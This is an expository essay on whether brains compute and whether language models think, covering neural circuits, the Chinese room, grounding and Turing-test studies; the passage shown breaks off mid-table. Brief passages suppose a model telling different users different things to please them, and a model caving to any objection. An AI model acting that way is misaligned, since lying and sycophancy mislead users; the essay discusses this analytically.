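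Brette asked in *Brains as Computers* whether "the brain computes the location of a sound" means anything more than that the animal perceives where the sound is. In this case it does, because everyone in the dispute agrees that guinea pigs can locate sounds but they disagree about the intermediate steps. The two schemes also predict different failures. Damage to part of an owl's row of neurons should impair its ability to locate sounds from some directions but not others, whereas weakening one side in an animal that compares the two sides should shift its judgement of every direction. Brette's complaint is fair against someone who says only that the brain "computes" the location, without choosing between such schemes, because that adds very little.

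### Equations without steps

Brette also argues that neuroscientists confuse algorithms with laws. In his view neurons, like planets, obey laws without carrying out a sequence of operations, and he cites the model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. In outline, it is

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = I - I_{\text{Na}} - I_{\text{K}} - I_{\text{leak}}$$

where $V$ is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, $C$ is a constant that describes how much charge the membrane stores, $I$ is the current coming in, and the other terms are currents of sodium, potassium and other ions leaving through the membrane. The sodium and potassium currents themselves depend on the voltage, and this feedback produces the spike. A laptop simulates the neuron by calculating the currents, moving the voltage forward by perhaps a hundredth of a millisecond, and repeating. The neuron does nothing of the kind,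 because its voltage changes continuously.

This is a good argument against saying that neurons run algorithms, but they could still compute, because analog computers also change continuously. Vannevar Bush's differential analyser of 1931 solved differential equations with turning shafts that obeyed physical laws just as neurons do. The analyser computed because the rotation of its shafts represented quantities in the problem being solved. A planet's position doesn't represent anything, so on Maley's definition the planet doesn't compute.

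A related objection is that brains don't separate software from hardware. Following the neuroscientist Anthony Bell, Brette says that engineers design a computer's physical parts so that they don't interfere with its logic, which lets the same machine run any program. In a brain, living cells continually rebuild themselves and their connections, so it is unlikely that anyone could copy a "program" out of it and leave the tissue behind. But Maley notes that analog computers may not divide neatly into a method and a physical mechanism either, so the lack of a division distinguishes brains from laptops but not from computing systems in general.

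The best-known example of intelligent-looking control without computation is James Watt's governor, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder discussed in 1995. The governor evened out the speed of early steam engines. The engine turned a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and a linkage narrowed the steam valve, which slowed the engine. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary governor that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. Watt's device regulates the engine without going through these steps. The arms and the engine continuously affect each other, and van Gelder suggested that much of cognition might work in the same way.

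Van Gelder and the philosopher William Bechtel disagreed about whether the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. At a steady speed the angle $\theta$ between the arms and the spindle satisfies $\cos\theta = g/(l\omega^2)$, where $l$ is the length of the arms, $\omega$ the speed of rotation and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, so one can calculate the speed from the angle. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind, and van Gelder concluded that the angle is not a representation. Bechtel replied that it is, because the valve uses the angle to respond to the speed.

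If Bechtel is right, the governor nearly meets Maley's definition, so it is less impressive that the moth meets it. One could accept that governors are tiny analog computers. Simon (2024) observes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that many mechanisms used in analog computing work by this kind of coupling. Or one could set a harder test and require a state that still stands for something after that thing has stopped acting on it. The governor fails this test because its arms drop if someone disconnects the spindle from the engine.

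Brette's criticism of "neural codes" is also about representation. An experimenter who plays sounds while recording a neuron knows both the sounds and the spikes and can learn to infer one from the other, but the brain has only the spikes. Brette argues that the experimenter reads the code, and that a correlation between a neuron's activity and a sound doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses the activity as a sign of the sound. Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply that Brette misdescribes the causal claims researchers make when they break a system into parts and ask what each part contributes. They consider this kind of analysis coherent and essential for building models of the brain. *Commentary on Brette* treats the dispute as one about explanation, since coding suits people who explain a system by the functions of its parts, while Brette wants to explain it by physical causes. A study can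 provide both kinds of explanation if the experimenter changes the supposed code and observes what the animal does.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Correlations can mislead, even in a system that certainly computes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. This let Jonas and Kording simulate it exactly and record every transistor while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Because engineers know how the chip works, Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods gave the right answer.

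They first disabled one transistor at a time, the equivalent of brain damage, and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others had no effect. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do.

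They also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons "tuned" to a stimulus. A few were strongly tuned, although they had no direct role in setting the brightness. The relation was real and an observer could have used it, but the chip did not use it, which is the problem Brette warns about.

Other methods did no better or only partly succeeded:

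- Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that looked like brain waves but revealed little about how information moved through the chip.
- A statistical test of which regions influence which others found some real connections and missed others. It detected the influence of the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, on the accumulator, which holds results, but missed the influence in the other direction in Pitfall.
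- Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Nobody could have worked out from these patterns how the chip carries out an instruction.

If these methods fail to find an algorithm in a brain, that is weak evidence that the brain has none, because they also failed to find one in a chip that was running a program. The study is an equal problem for people who think brains compute, because a neuron's tuning to a stimulus is weak evidence of what the neuron does.

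Jonas and Kording point out several limits to the comparison. Brains are far more parallel than the chip, and they evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. The games used many of the chip's functions at once, and disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation. They add that a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone had one. The chip study didn't start from such a hypothesis, whereas Carr and Konishi had Jeffress's design and knew which delays to look for.

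### The fly's compass

The best recent case of a circuit that matches a specified computation is the one that keeps track of which way a fruit fly is facing. In the light, a fly can use landmarks. In the dark, it has to add up its own turns, so that its heading after time $t$ is

$$\theta(t) = \theta(0) + \int_0^t \omega(s)\,ds$$

where $\omega$ is how fast it is turning. A fly that turns at 90 degrees per second for half a second, for example, has to update its heading by 45 degrees.

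In the 1990s theorists proposed a circuit that could do this, now called a ring attractor, to explain neurons in rats that fire when the animal faces a particular direction. The detailed structure of a real circuit became known only later, from work on flies (Chang, Huang and Lo, 2023, *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits*). In the basic design, described in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, neurons form a ring, at least in their connections, and the position of a single "bump" of activity on the ring represents the heading. Nearby neurons excite one another, which sustains the bump, and broader inhibition prevents other bumps from forming.

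To add up turns, the circuit also needs a way to move the bump. In the proposed design, two more groups of neurons receive signals from the compass neurons and send signals back. One group's connections are shifted one way round the ring, and the other's are shifted the opposite way. When the animal isn't turning, the two groups balance and the bump stays still. When it turns clockwise, one group becomes more active and moves the bump along the ring for as long as the turn lasts. An anticlockwise turn makes the other group more active, which moves the bump the other way.

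Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found these neurons by recording neural activity in flies that were held by the head but could walk. One population responded to heading and turning together, with some neurons excited by clockwise turns and others by anticlockwise turns. Their connections to the compass neurons had the shifts needed to update the heading when the fly turned in darkness.

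Experimenters have also moved the bump to a chosen place on the ring by activating neurons there with light. In 2019 Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues artificially shifted the bump in flies that were walking in a steady direction. The flies turned in the direction that would bring the bump back to its earlier position, although they had already been going the right way. So the bump affects how the fly steers and doesn't merely correlate with its heading. The fly uses it as a sign of its heading, and that sign can be wrong.

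The fly's compass also passes the test that the steam governor failed. In the dark, nothing outside the fly holds the bump in place, but the bump still represents the fly's heading, with errors that build up over time. The compass meets the main conditions of the accounts of computation discussed earlier. The circuit would have responded differently to different turns, it has a biological function, its states represent something, and the bump's movement mirrors the fly's.

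Theory has also helped explain the details. The model in *Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models* learns its connections during development by a rule that real neurons could plausibly follow. The resulting connections are very similar to the fly's, and the model reproduces the results of experiments that move the bump with light. In *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit*, Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and colleagues (2024) asked why insects represent heading by activity that rises and falls around the ring like a sine wave. They showed that many circuits could represent a direction, and that the sine wave resists noise best if the connections follow a similar pattern, as they roughly do in flies and locusts.

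The head direction circuits of flies and locusts differ, however. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled both and found that each can work as a ring attractor. The fly circuit's pattern of inhibition lets it respond faster to turns, while extra connections in the locust circuit make it more tolerant of noise. Describing only the cells and their connections would produce two different accounts, whereas the computational description explains what the circuits have in common and why their differences matter.

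The fly's compass seems to do everything an analog computer has to do, because the laws it obeys make the bump's position equal a sum of turns, and the fly steers by the result. Brette could still say, correctly, that the compass is a dynamical system that executes no sequence of steps, but an analog computer doesn't seem to need one.

### Alternatives to the computer metaphor

The fly's compass is a small part of a small brain, and neuroscientists still disagree about how far such cases generalise. Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, accepts that brains don't have the architecture of a digital computer but argues that they "almost certainly" compute at every scale, from single neurons to large networks. The evidence is much better for some of these scales than for others, and nobody has mapped the circuit behind a complex decision such as whether to move house. In The Transmitter's *Brains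 aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2 December 2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debated whether to describe brain activity as computation at all.

Some critics argue that no amount of computing could explain human intelligence. The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith point out that people cope with systems, such as the weather and other people, that are too complex for anyone to model accurately. A computer could cope with these systems only by modelling them, they argue, so brains aren't computers. Like van Gelder, they think people cope by being coupled to their surroundings.

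Simon replies that this depends on what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with an accurate model would, then people don't cope, because they get caught in storms and misjudge their friends. If it means getting by, then computers can help with that too, without an accurate model of everything. A rule such as "take a coat if the sky is dark" is easy to compute and often good enough.

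Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the brain is too complex to simulate. Simon distinguishes simulating a human kind of brain from exactly reproducing what a particular brain will do. Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that simulating a human kind of brain is impossible. Exactly reproducing a particular brain's behavior might be impossible even if brains are computers, because a tiny error in the simulation could grow until the simulated person made different choices, though those choices might be just as human.

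*The Brain, In Theory* (Brette, 2026) argues that concepts from engineering fit living things badly, because evolution doesn't work to a plan. A summary on Brette's website, also titled *The brain, in theory*, proposes seeing the brain instead as a self-organised, developing community of living cells. Brette also studies Paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims and reacts to its surroundings without neurons. If one cell can do this, a theory that treats neurons as simple components probably leaves out a lot of what they do. But this doesn't rule out that neurons also compute. The objection from engineering doesn't rule it out either, because the heart also evolved without a plan and it literally pumps blood.

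In a *Nature* review that Brette's publisher quotes, Àlex Gómez-Marín called Brette's book "intense and intricate" and praised it for challenging "ossified theoretical frameworks" and for defending the view that theory does more than serve experiment. In the *Times Literary Supplement*, the philosopher Tim Crane judged that Brette makes a strong case that there is no reason to think the brain is literally a computer.

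In *大脑是不是一台计算机？* ("Is the brain a computer?"), a review in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, Wang Xie (2026) reports Crane's verdict but is less convinced. Wang finds the book's case mostly theoretical, with little support from experiments or engineering, and doubts that Brette can offer a working alternative. Wang argues that to study a self-organised community of cells, researchers have to take it apart and control its variables, which means treating it as a machine again. Wang sees the danger in treating the brain only as a machine. This is a fair challenge to Brette's proposal, though Brette could be right about what is wrong with the computational theory without having a better one. In Brain Inspired's *BI 244 Marco Facchin*, the philosopher Marco Facchin wants to explore approaches to the mind that don't rely on computation but sees no need to give up computational models. Facchin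 objects mainly to the claim that the mind and brain are computers.

The experiments on owls and flies support the claim that some brain circuits literally compute. They don't contradict Crane's verdict, which is about the stronger claim that the brain is a computer.

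## Philosophical arguments over whether language models think

Language models compute on every account discussed so far, so the remaining question is whether any of that computing is thinking. Some philosophers set out what anything must be like in order to think, then check whether a language model fits. They start from different ideas of thinking, so they can agree about how a model works and still disagree about whether it thinks.

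### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows, because a thinking ChatGPT would have to be both rational and not rational. Whether the premises are true depends on what "rational" means. Under the definition set out in *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026), a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm its conclusion.

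Stoljar and Zhang think ChatGPT would fail this standard because it would draw conclusions about things from beliefs about words. It learned from text, so it would start from a belief such as that "Paris" usually comes after "the capital of France is", and conclude that Paris is the capital of France. A thinker that kept reasoning this way would get most of its inferences wrong. For example, the word "cheese" often follows "the moon is made of", but that is no reason to believe anything about the moon.

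To show that thinkers must be rational, they imagine someone who never responds correctly to evidence. They say it would be better to suppose that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is such an irrational one. They allow for ordinary human error, since a rational thinker needs to get most inferences right, not all of them.

A weakness of the claim that ChatGPT would be irrational is that facts about words are often good evidence about things. A historian who finds the same date for a battle in ten independent chronicles has good reason to believe it. Similarly, that a great many texts call Paris the capital of France makes it more likely that Paris is the capital, and the definition requires only confirmation. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that the historian understands the chronicles, whereas ChatGPT has no way to get from the words to what they stand for, but their argument would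 then depend on a further claim about what a system can learn from text alone.

ChatGPT's conclusions might also be about words. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang accept this possibility but think it helps very little, because the model would then make correct inferences only about tokens. By Stoljar and Zhang's own definition, though, such a model would be rational, so their argument wouldn't rule out that it thinks, though it would think only about text.

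Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that thinkers must be rational. They argue that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and that anyone who makes inferences is thinking. So if ChatGPT were irrational, it would be a thinker. They point out that an "incorrect inference" is unlike "kosher bacon", which isn't bacon. A maths teacher who marks an inference wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference.

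That student presumably gets other inferences right, whereas Stoljar and Zhang have in mind someone who never does. But on some theories of inference, someone who always gets inferences wrong can still be thinking. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that a step is an inference if it follows a rule that is built into the mind and depends on the structure of the thoughts, not their subject. The rule can be a bad one, so a mind that always reasoned "If it rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it rained" would still be inferring every time. Cameron Buckner has a looser theory, on which animals infer when they treat a new situation like earlier ones it resembles. His example is a group of lions that learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed, where a giraffe can't easily kick. If a lioness misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked, she has still made an inference.

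To defend their premise, Stoljar and Zhang need a theory on which nobody can have beliefs unless most of their beliefs and inferences are reasonable. The philosopher Donald Davidson held such a view, but anyone who rejects it can reject the argument.

### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models such as ChatGPT think, they probably think only by association, with each thought simply triggering the next. A mind that worked this way would be arational, meaning that standards of good and bad reasoning don't apply to it. A rock is also arational, but because it doesn't think at all. Someone who hears "unscrupulous" and thinks of lawyers has made an association without drawing a conclusion, and we would still call this thinking. Gottlieb and colleagues assume without argument that models have mental states that represent the world.

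They test this by asking what it takes to change a transition. An inferential transition depends on reasons, so a good reason against it should be able to change it. Reasons have little effect on an association. Someone who got sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel ill at the smell of it even after learning that the sickness came from poison somebody had added. Psychologists weaken associations through extinction and counterconditioning. In extinction, they repeatedly present one thing without the other, so a dog that keeps hearing a bell without getting food stops salivating at the sound. In counterconditioning, they attach an opposite value to something, for example by using a shock collar on a dog that likes to leave the yard. A transition that only these methods can change directly is probably associative.

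Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing what a language model does. One is to continue its original training on new text. Suppose a model has learned only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and so always produces "furiously" after "sleep". If engineers then train it on Wikipedia, where "sleep" often appears without "furiously", the model will gradually stop producing that word, which looks like extinction.

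Engineers can also fine-tune a model, often by having people score its answers. A model that has learned from internet forums might reply "That's a stupid question". Raters give this a low score, training adjusts the network towards answers that score better, and the model stops giving that reply. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as counterconditioning, with the low score as the penalty.

Users and developers can also change settings such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less probable token. At a higher temperature, a model that always answered "France" to "Where is Paris?" might sometimes answer "In France" instead. But changing the temperature affects every transition rather than targeting particular ones. Gottlieb and colleagues compare it to implanting electrodes that make someone think of food whenever she tries to solve an equation, which would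 reveal nothing about how she thought before the operation.

The last possible way to change a model's transitions is to talk to it. They deny that talking gives the model reasons in the relevant sense, so they conclude that only conditioning changes its transitions.

Their treatment of training is open to doubt. A child whose teacher marks her answers right or wrong also gets rewards and penalties for what she produces, and she may still end up following the rules of long division. So how someone acquired or lost a habit doesn't show what kind of habit it was. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention a network that, under the same training, first memorised answers to addition problems and later acquired a general method for solving them.

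### When a counterargument changes the answer

Suppose a model writes that all prime numbers are odd. The user objects that 2 is both prime and even. The model then withdraws its claim and writes that every prime except 2 is odd. If a person did this, we would say that a reason had changed her mind.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during a conversation. They think a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, so it can't acquire a new belief from a message. Philosophers disagree about whether a reason is a belief, a proposition or a fact, but they argue that on each view a reason can move a thinker only if she believes something. For example, a person who has never heard that vegetables are healthy doesn't eat them for that reason. Gottlieb and colleagues also consider whether a message could give the model a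 reason by redirecting its attention. They draw on the philosopher Susanna Siegel, who holds that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. To settle the question this way, we would already have to know whether the model makes inferences.

This seems too strict. Early in their paper, Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein use a similar distinction to reach the opposite conclusion about conversations. They suggest that a model's weights hold its lasting beliefs, while its activations, the temporary values inside the network, hold beliefs that can change during a conversation. The message about the number 2 changes the activations. Henry Molaison was in a comparable position. After brain surgery in 1953, he lost most of his ability to form new lasting memories, but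 he could still hold a conversation and solve problems. Forgetting a correction within minutes wouldn't mean he had failed to respond to it when he heard it.

The strict view also leaves no way for a model to show that it responds to reasons. If engineers change the weights, that counts as conditioning, and if the weights stay the same, the model doesn't count as having changed its beliefs. A test that can have only one result is not evidence for that result. Gottlieb and colleagues also state a weaker conclusion, that conversations at best leave us no better informed about what kind of mind a model has.

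The example about primes doesn't show that the model reasons, either. Developers train chatbots on human ratings, and people tend to like agreement, so the model may change its answer whenever someone objects. An experimenter could test this by giving the same model a sound counterargument, a faulty one of similar length and tone, and a bare "I disagree". If all three changed its answer equally often, it would be responding to disagreement rather than to reasons. If only the sound argument did, and this held for arguments unlike any in the training data, association would be an implausible explanation, because the model would have to distinguish good reasons from bad ones that were new to it.

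Some philosophers would still require more. Paul Boghossian, for example, holds that the reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion. Millière and Buckner think the case that language models reason is weak on demanding accounts like this one, especially those that also require beliefs and intentions. They think the case is stronger on accounts that require only procedures that work the same way whatever the subject matter. On Nicholas Shea's account, for example, completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, while inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A" does not depend on what A and B are.

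### "It only predicts the next token"

Many people think that nothing in a conversation could show that a model thinks, because they already know what it is doing. In "Talking about Large Language Models" (2024), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan discusses the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, we have really asked which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast collection of human text. He warns against taking words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" too literally when we apply them to a bare language model. He is more open to applying them to a larger system that contains a model and can check its output against the world. This view rests on the idea that such words apply only to beings that share a world with us and can correct their beliefs by consulting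 it. Anyone who disagrees must either reject that requirement or argue that models meet it.

A cruder argument is that a model can't think because it only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores later training, in which developers optimise models for other things, such as helpful answers. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured whatever got genes copied, but it doesn't follow that copying genes is all that people do. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, raise the same objection to arguments of the form "it's just an X". A hundred-dollar bill, for example, is dyed linen and cotton but is also worth a hundred dollars.

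*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that token prediction rules out thinking only if the two are competing explanations of what a model writes and token prediction is the better one. It isn't obvious that they compete, any more than a description of someone's nerve cells competes with the claim that she is thinking. A system that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has to predict a token, but it also has a logic problem to solve. Token prediction also isn't clearly the better explanation, because it fits anything a model might write and so doesn't help us predict which problems the model will get right.

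This rebuts a bad argument that language models don't think, but it gives no reason to believe that they do. Autocomplete on a phone also predicts words, and hardly anyone believes that it thinks. Facts about mechanism can also count against thinking. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. Its conversation might be excellent, but the fact that it only looks up replies would be a good reason to deny that it thinks, because it never works anything out. Millière and Buckner note that language models aren't like this, since they produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

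Critics who say that a language model "only predicts tokens" haven't identified anything that thinking requires and the model lacks. Critics who try to identify what is missing usually say either that the model doesn't understand the symbols it uses or that those symbols aren't connected to the world.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument about understanding is John Searle's, from "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). Searle imagines himself in a locked room. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes and uses a rulebook in English to look up which symbols to send back. With a good enough rulebook, his answers might be indistinguishable from a native speaker's. But he doesn't understand Chinese, even though he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that no system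 can understand a language just by running a program.

Searle's argument applies to every possible program, so it would apply to language models however good they became. He thought that a thinker must grasp what its symbols mean, and that rules about the shapes of symbols can never provide this. He did think that brains are machines that understand, but he attributed their understanding to their biology.

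The most common response, the systems reply, is that even if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does. *Does AI Understand the World?* compares this to a brain, in which no single neuron understands machine learning but all the neurons together may. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can say that his head would now contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese but can't communicate with the other. This sounds odd, but the premise that a man could memorise such a rulebook is odd too.

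For a language model, the rulebook would consist of arithmetic. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so a person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. Intuitions about whether anything in such a room understands are hard to trust. Searle could rightly reply that speed has nothing to do with meaning, but that would not make the intuitions more reliable.

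Searle's Chinese room thought experiment shows that someone can carry out the steps of a program without understanding what the program is about. But neurons don't understand what they are doing either, and people still understand things, so it doesn't follow that nothing in the room understands. Searle's opponents must reject the inference that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't, and they then need an independent reason to think that the system does.

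### Connecting words to the world

A language model may also lack a connection between its words and the things they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who tries to learn an unfamiliar language using only a dictionary written in that language can only go from one unknown word to another. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

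Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts to imitate one of the islanders. Then the other islander invents a catapult and writes about it. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't know what a catapult is, because it has only encountered the messages. They apply the same reasoning to language models.

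Their argument assumes that a mind needs more direct contact with things than text can give it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a causal chain runs from cats to what people write about cats, and then to a model's internal states. They add that scientists routinely form hypotheses about things nobody can see, such as microscopic particles, from the patterns those things produce. A capable enough octopus, they argue, could similarly work out what kinds of objects would lead the islanders to write their messages. They don't claim that the octopus would succeed, and they leave open whether it can represent the catapult.

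Many current models also take in images, and some control robots, so an argument about text-only training doesn't apply to them. But a model may not need images to represent the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's internal state represents the world if training selected it for keeping track of the world. Fine-tuning can select for such states when people reward a model for factual accuracy. Researchers can then test whether a particular model has them by examining its network.

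Some of the literature on grounding concerns a different question, whether the text models produce means anything. The philosopher Saul Kripke held that a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers going back to when that person was given the name. So people who know almost nothing about Aristotle can still talk about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that the names models use can refer in the same way, because models got them from human writers. But on Kripke's account, each speaker must intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that meaningful output requires intentions of this kind, and that language models don't have them. Others reply that a model's design can take the place of the intention, or that even people pass on names without one.

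Knowing whether a model's sentences have meaning wouldn't settle whether the model thinks. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who reads French sentences aloud without understanding them still has thoughts, even though the sentences may mean nothing as she uses them. Conversely, a library is full of meaningful sentences but has no thoughts.

Grounding does matter for the argument from rationality. If a model's internal states can be about Paris and not only the word "Paris", then Stoljar and Zhang lose their main reason for saying that a thinking ChatGPT would be irrational. They present their argument as different from Bender and Koller's, but it seems to depend on a similar claim about the limits of text.

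### Starting from what models do

Cappelen and Dever defend about the strongest affirmative view there is. They start from what they regard as simple observations. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If it attributes *The Varieties of Reference* to John McDowell and a user replies that Gareth Evans wrote the book, it accepts the correction. They then add a series of links between mental abilities:

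- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs.
- To answer a question is to act, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and plans. They call this the Whole Hog Thesis, which does not cover consciousness. They try not to rely on any particular theory of what minds are made of. People know that a friend has beliefs without examining the friend's brain, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to require more evidence for a machine.

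An opponent has to reject either the observations or the links. A satnav reliably answers questions about how far it is to the station, but few people would infer that it has intentions. The link from answering to intentions therefore fails if "answers" means only what a satnav does. If it means what a person does, the claim that ChatGPT answers questions already assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove. Cappelen and Dever can reply that ChatGPT handles a far wider range of questions than a satnav, and can also explain and revise its answers. That is true, but the argument then depends on how well ChatGPT does these things, and finding that out takes more than simple observation.

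Masley also concludes that current models think, but argues from theories of the mind. Masley aims to show that most leading theories either imply that models think or make it likely enough to take seriously, so the argument doesn't require accepting any one theory first. Masley holds that being human-like consists of having a particular combination of simpler properties, none of which is human-like on its own, and rejects the popular view of the mind as a single unit. An opponent must therefore find something in thinking that can't be broken down into simpler properties, such as a conscious observer who manages the rest.

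Masley imagines taking a current model back to 1960 and is fairly sure that serious people would have said someone had built a thinking machine. They probably would have, but first impressions are poor evidence that a machine thinks. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned people's statements back into questions, and some users believed it understood them. Masley argues more convincingly that using mental words for machines misleads people when it implies abilities a model lacks, and that avoiding those words is just as misleading when it implies the model lacks abilities it has.

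### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious. They go through the main theories of mental representation and conclude that language models represent the world. But they leave open whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, because these also have to guide action in a stable way.

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Coding agents seem to fit this well. An agent may divide a task into parts, write a plan, run tests, and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that it wants the program to work and believes that a certain file contains the error. Goldstein and Levinstein's reasons for hesitating include that the agent's goals come from its user and that it starts each session with no memory of the last. Neither reason seems decisive, since employees also get many of their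 goals from other people, and many products now let a model keep notes between sessions.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. If slightly rewording a prompt leads a model to contradict itself, it is hard to say which of the two claims it believes. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it, in which case the changes would be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

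According to representationalism, the rival theory to interpretationism, a belief is an internal state that stands for something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. This makes it easier to investigate whether a model has beliefs, since researchers can inspect every number inside it. To deny that models have beliefs, a critic who accepts representationalism has to show that their internal states don't play that part, while one who accepts interpretationism has to explain what agents do at least as well without mentioning beliefs.

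### A middle position

Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They think people's widespread habit of attributing mental states to chatbots is some evidence that the attributions are correct, although science could show otherwise. They compare this to the word "plant". Biologists discovered that kelp isn't a plant, but they relied on ordinary usage to work out roughly which group of organisms the word referred to.

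The habit of attributing mental states to models deserves more weight for some states than for others. Some philosophers think that having a belief requires only an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues think it is reasonable to say that models have beliefs in this sense, along with desires and knowledge, provided they meet the conditions. They are much more cautious about states that seem to require a richly integrated mind, such as consciousness and rational deliberation. They would therefore accept "the model believes that the shop closes at six" more readily than "the model thought carefully about when to go". The dispute about thinking is often about sentences of the second kind.

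They don't think strange mistakes rule out these simpler states. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer "two", although the story is about Noah. These people match the question to a familiar answer without checking it, but they still have beliefs. A model that gives the standard answer to an altered riddle may be making a similar mistake.

One objection is that this simpler definition makes the claim trivial, since models must have beliefs if "belief" means whatever models happen to have. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that the definition picks out a real kind of mental state, even if it leaves out much of what human beliefs involve. An opponent has to deny that such a state is mental at all, and then decide what to say about animals, whose beliefs may also be much simpler than ours.

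## What performance on tests and tasks shows

Cappelen and Dever's case that ChatGPT thinks depends on how well it answers questions and revises its answers. Tests can measure this, and Turing proposed the most famous one in 1950.

### The imitation game

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator has to decide which one is the person. Turing argued that if interrogators can't reliably tell, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

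Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, sets out three claims that can't all be true: anything that passes the test can think, current language models pass it, and current language models don't think. Someone who accepts the third claim has to reject one of the others. The claim that models pass used to be the easiest to reject, but experiments that first circulated in 2025 have made that difficult.

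Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 students and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes. Some models received only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. To check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent, some games used ELIZA, the simple chatbot from the 1960s. A later experiment lasted 15 minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human:

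| Machine | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
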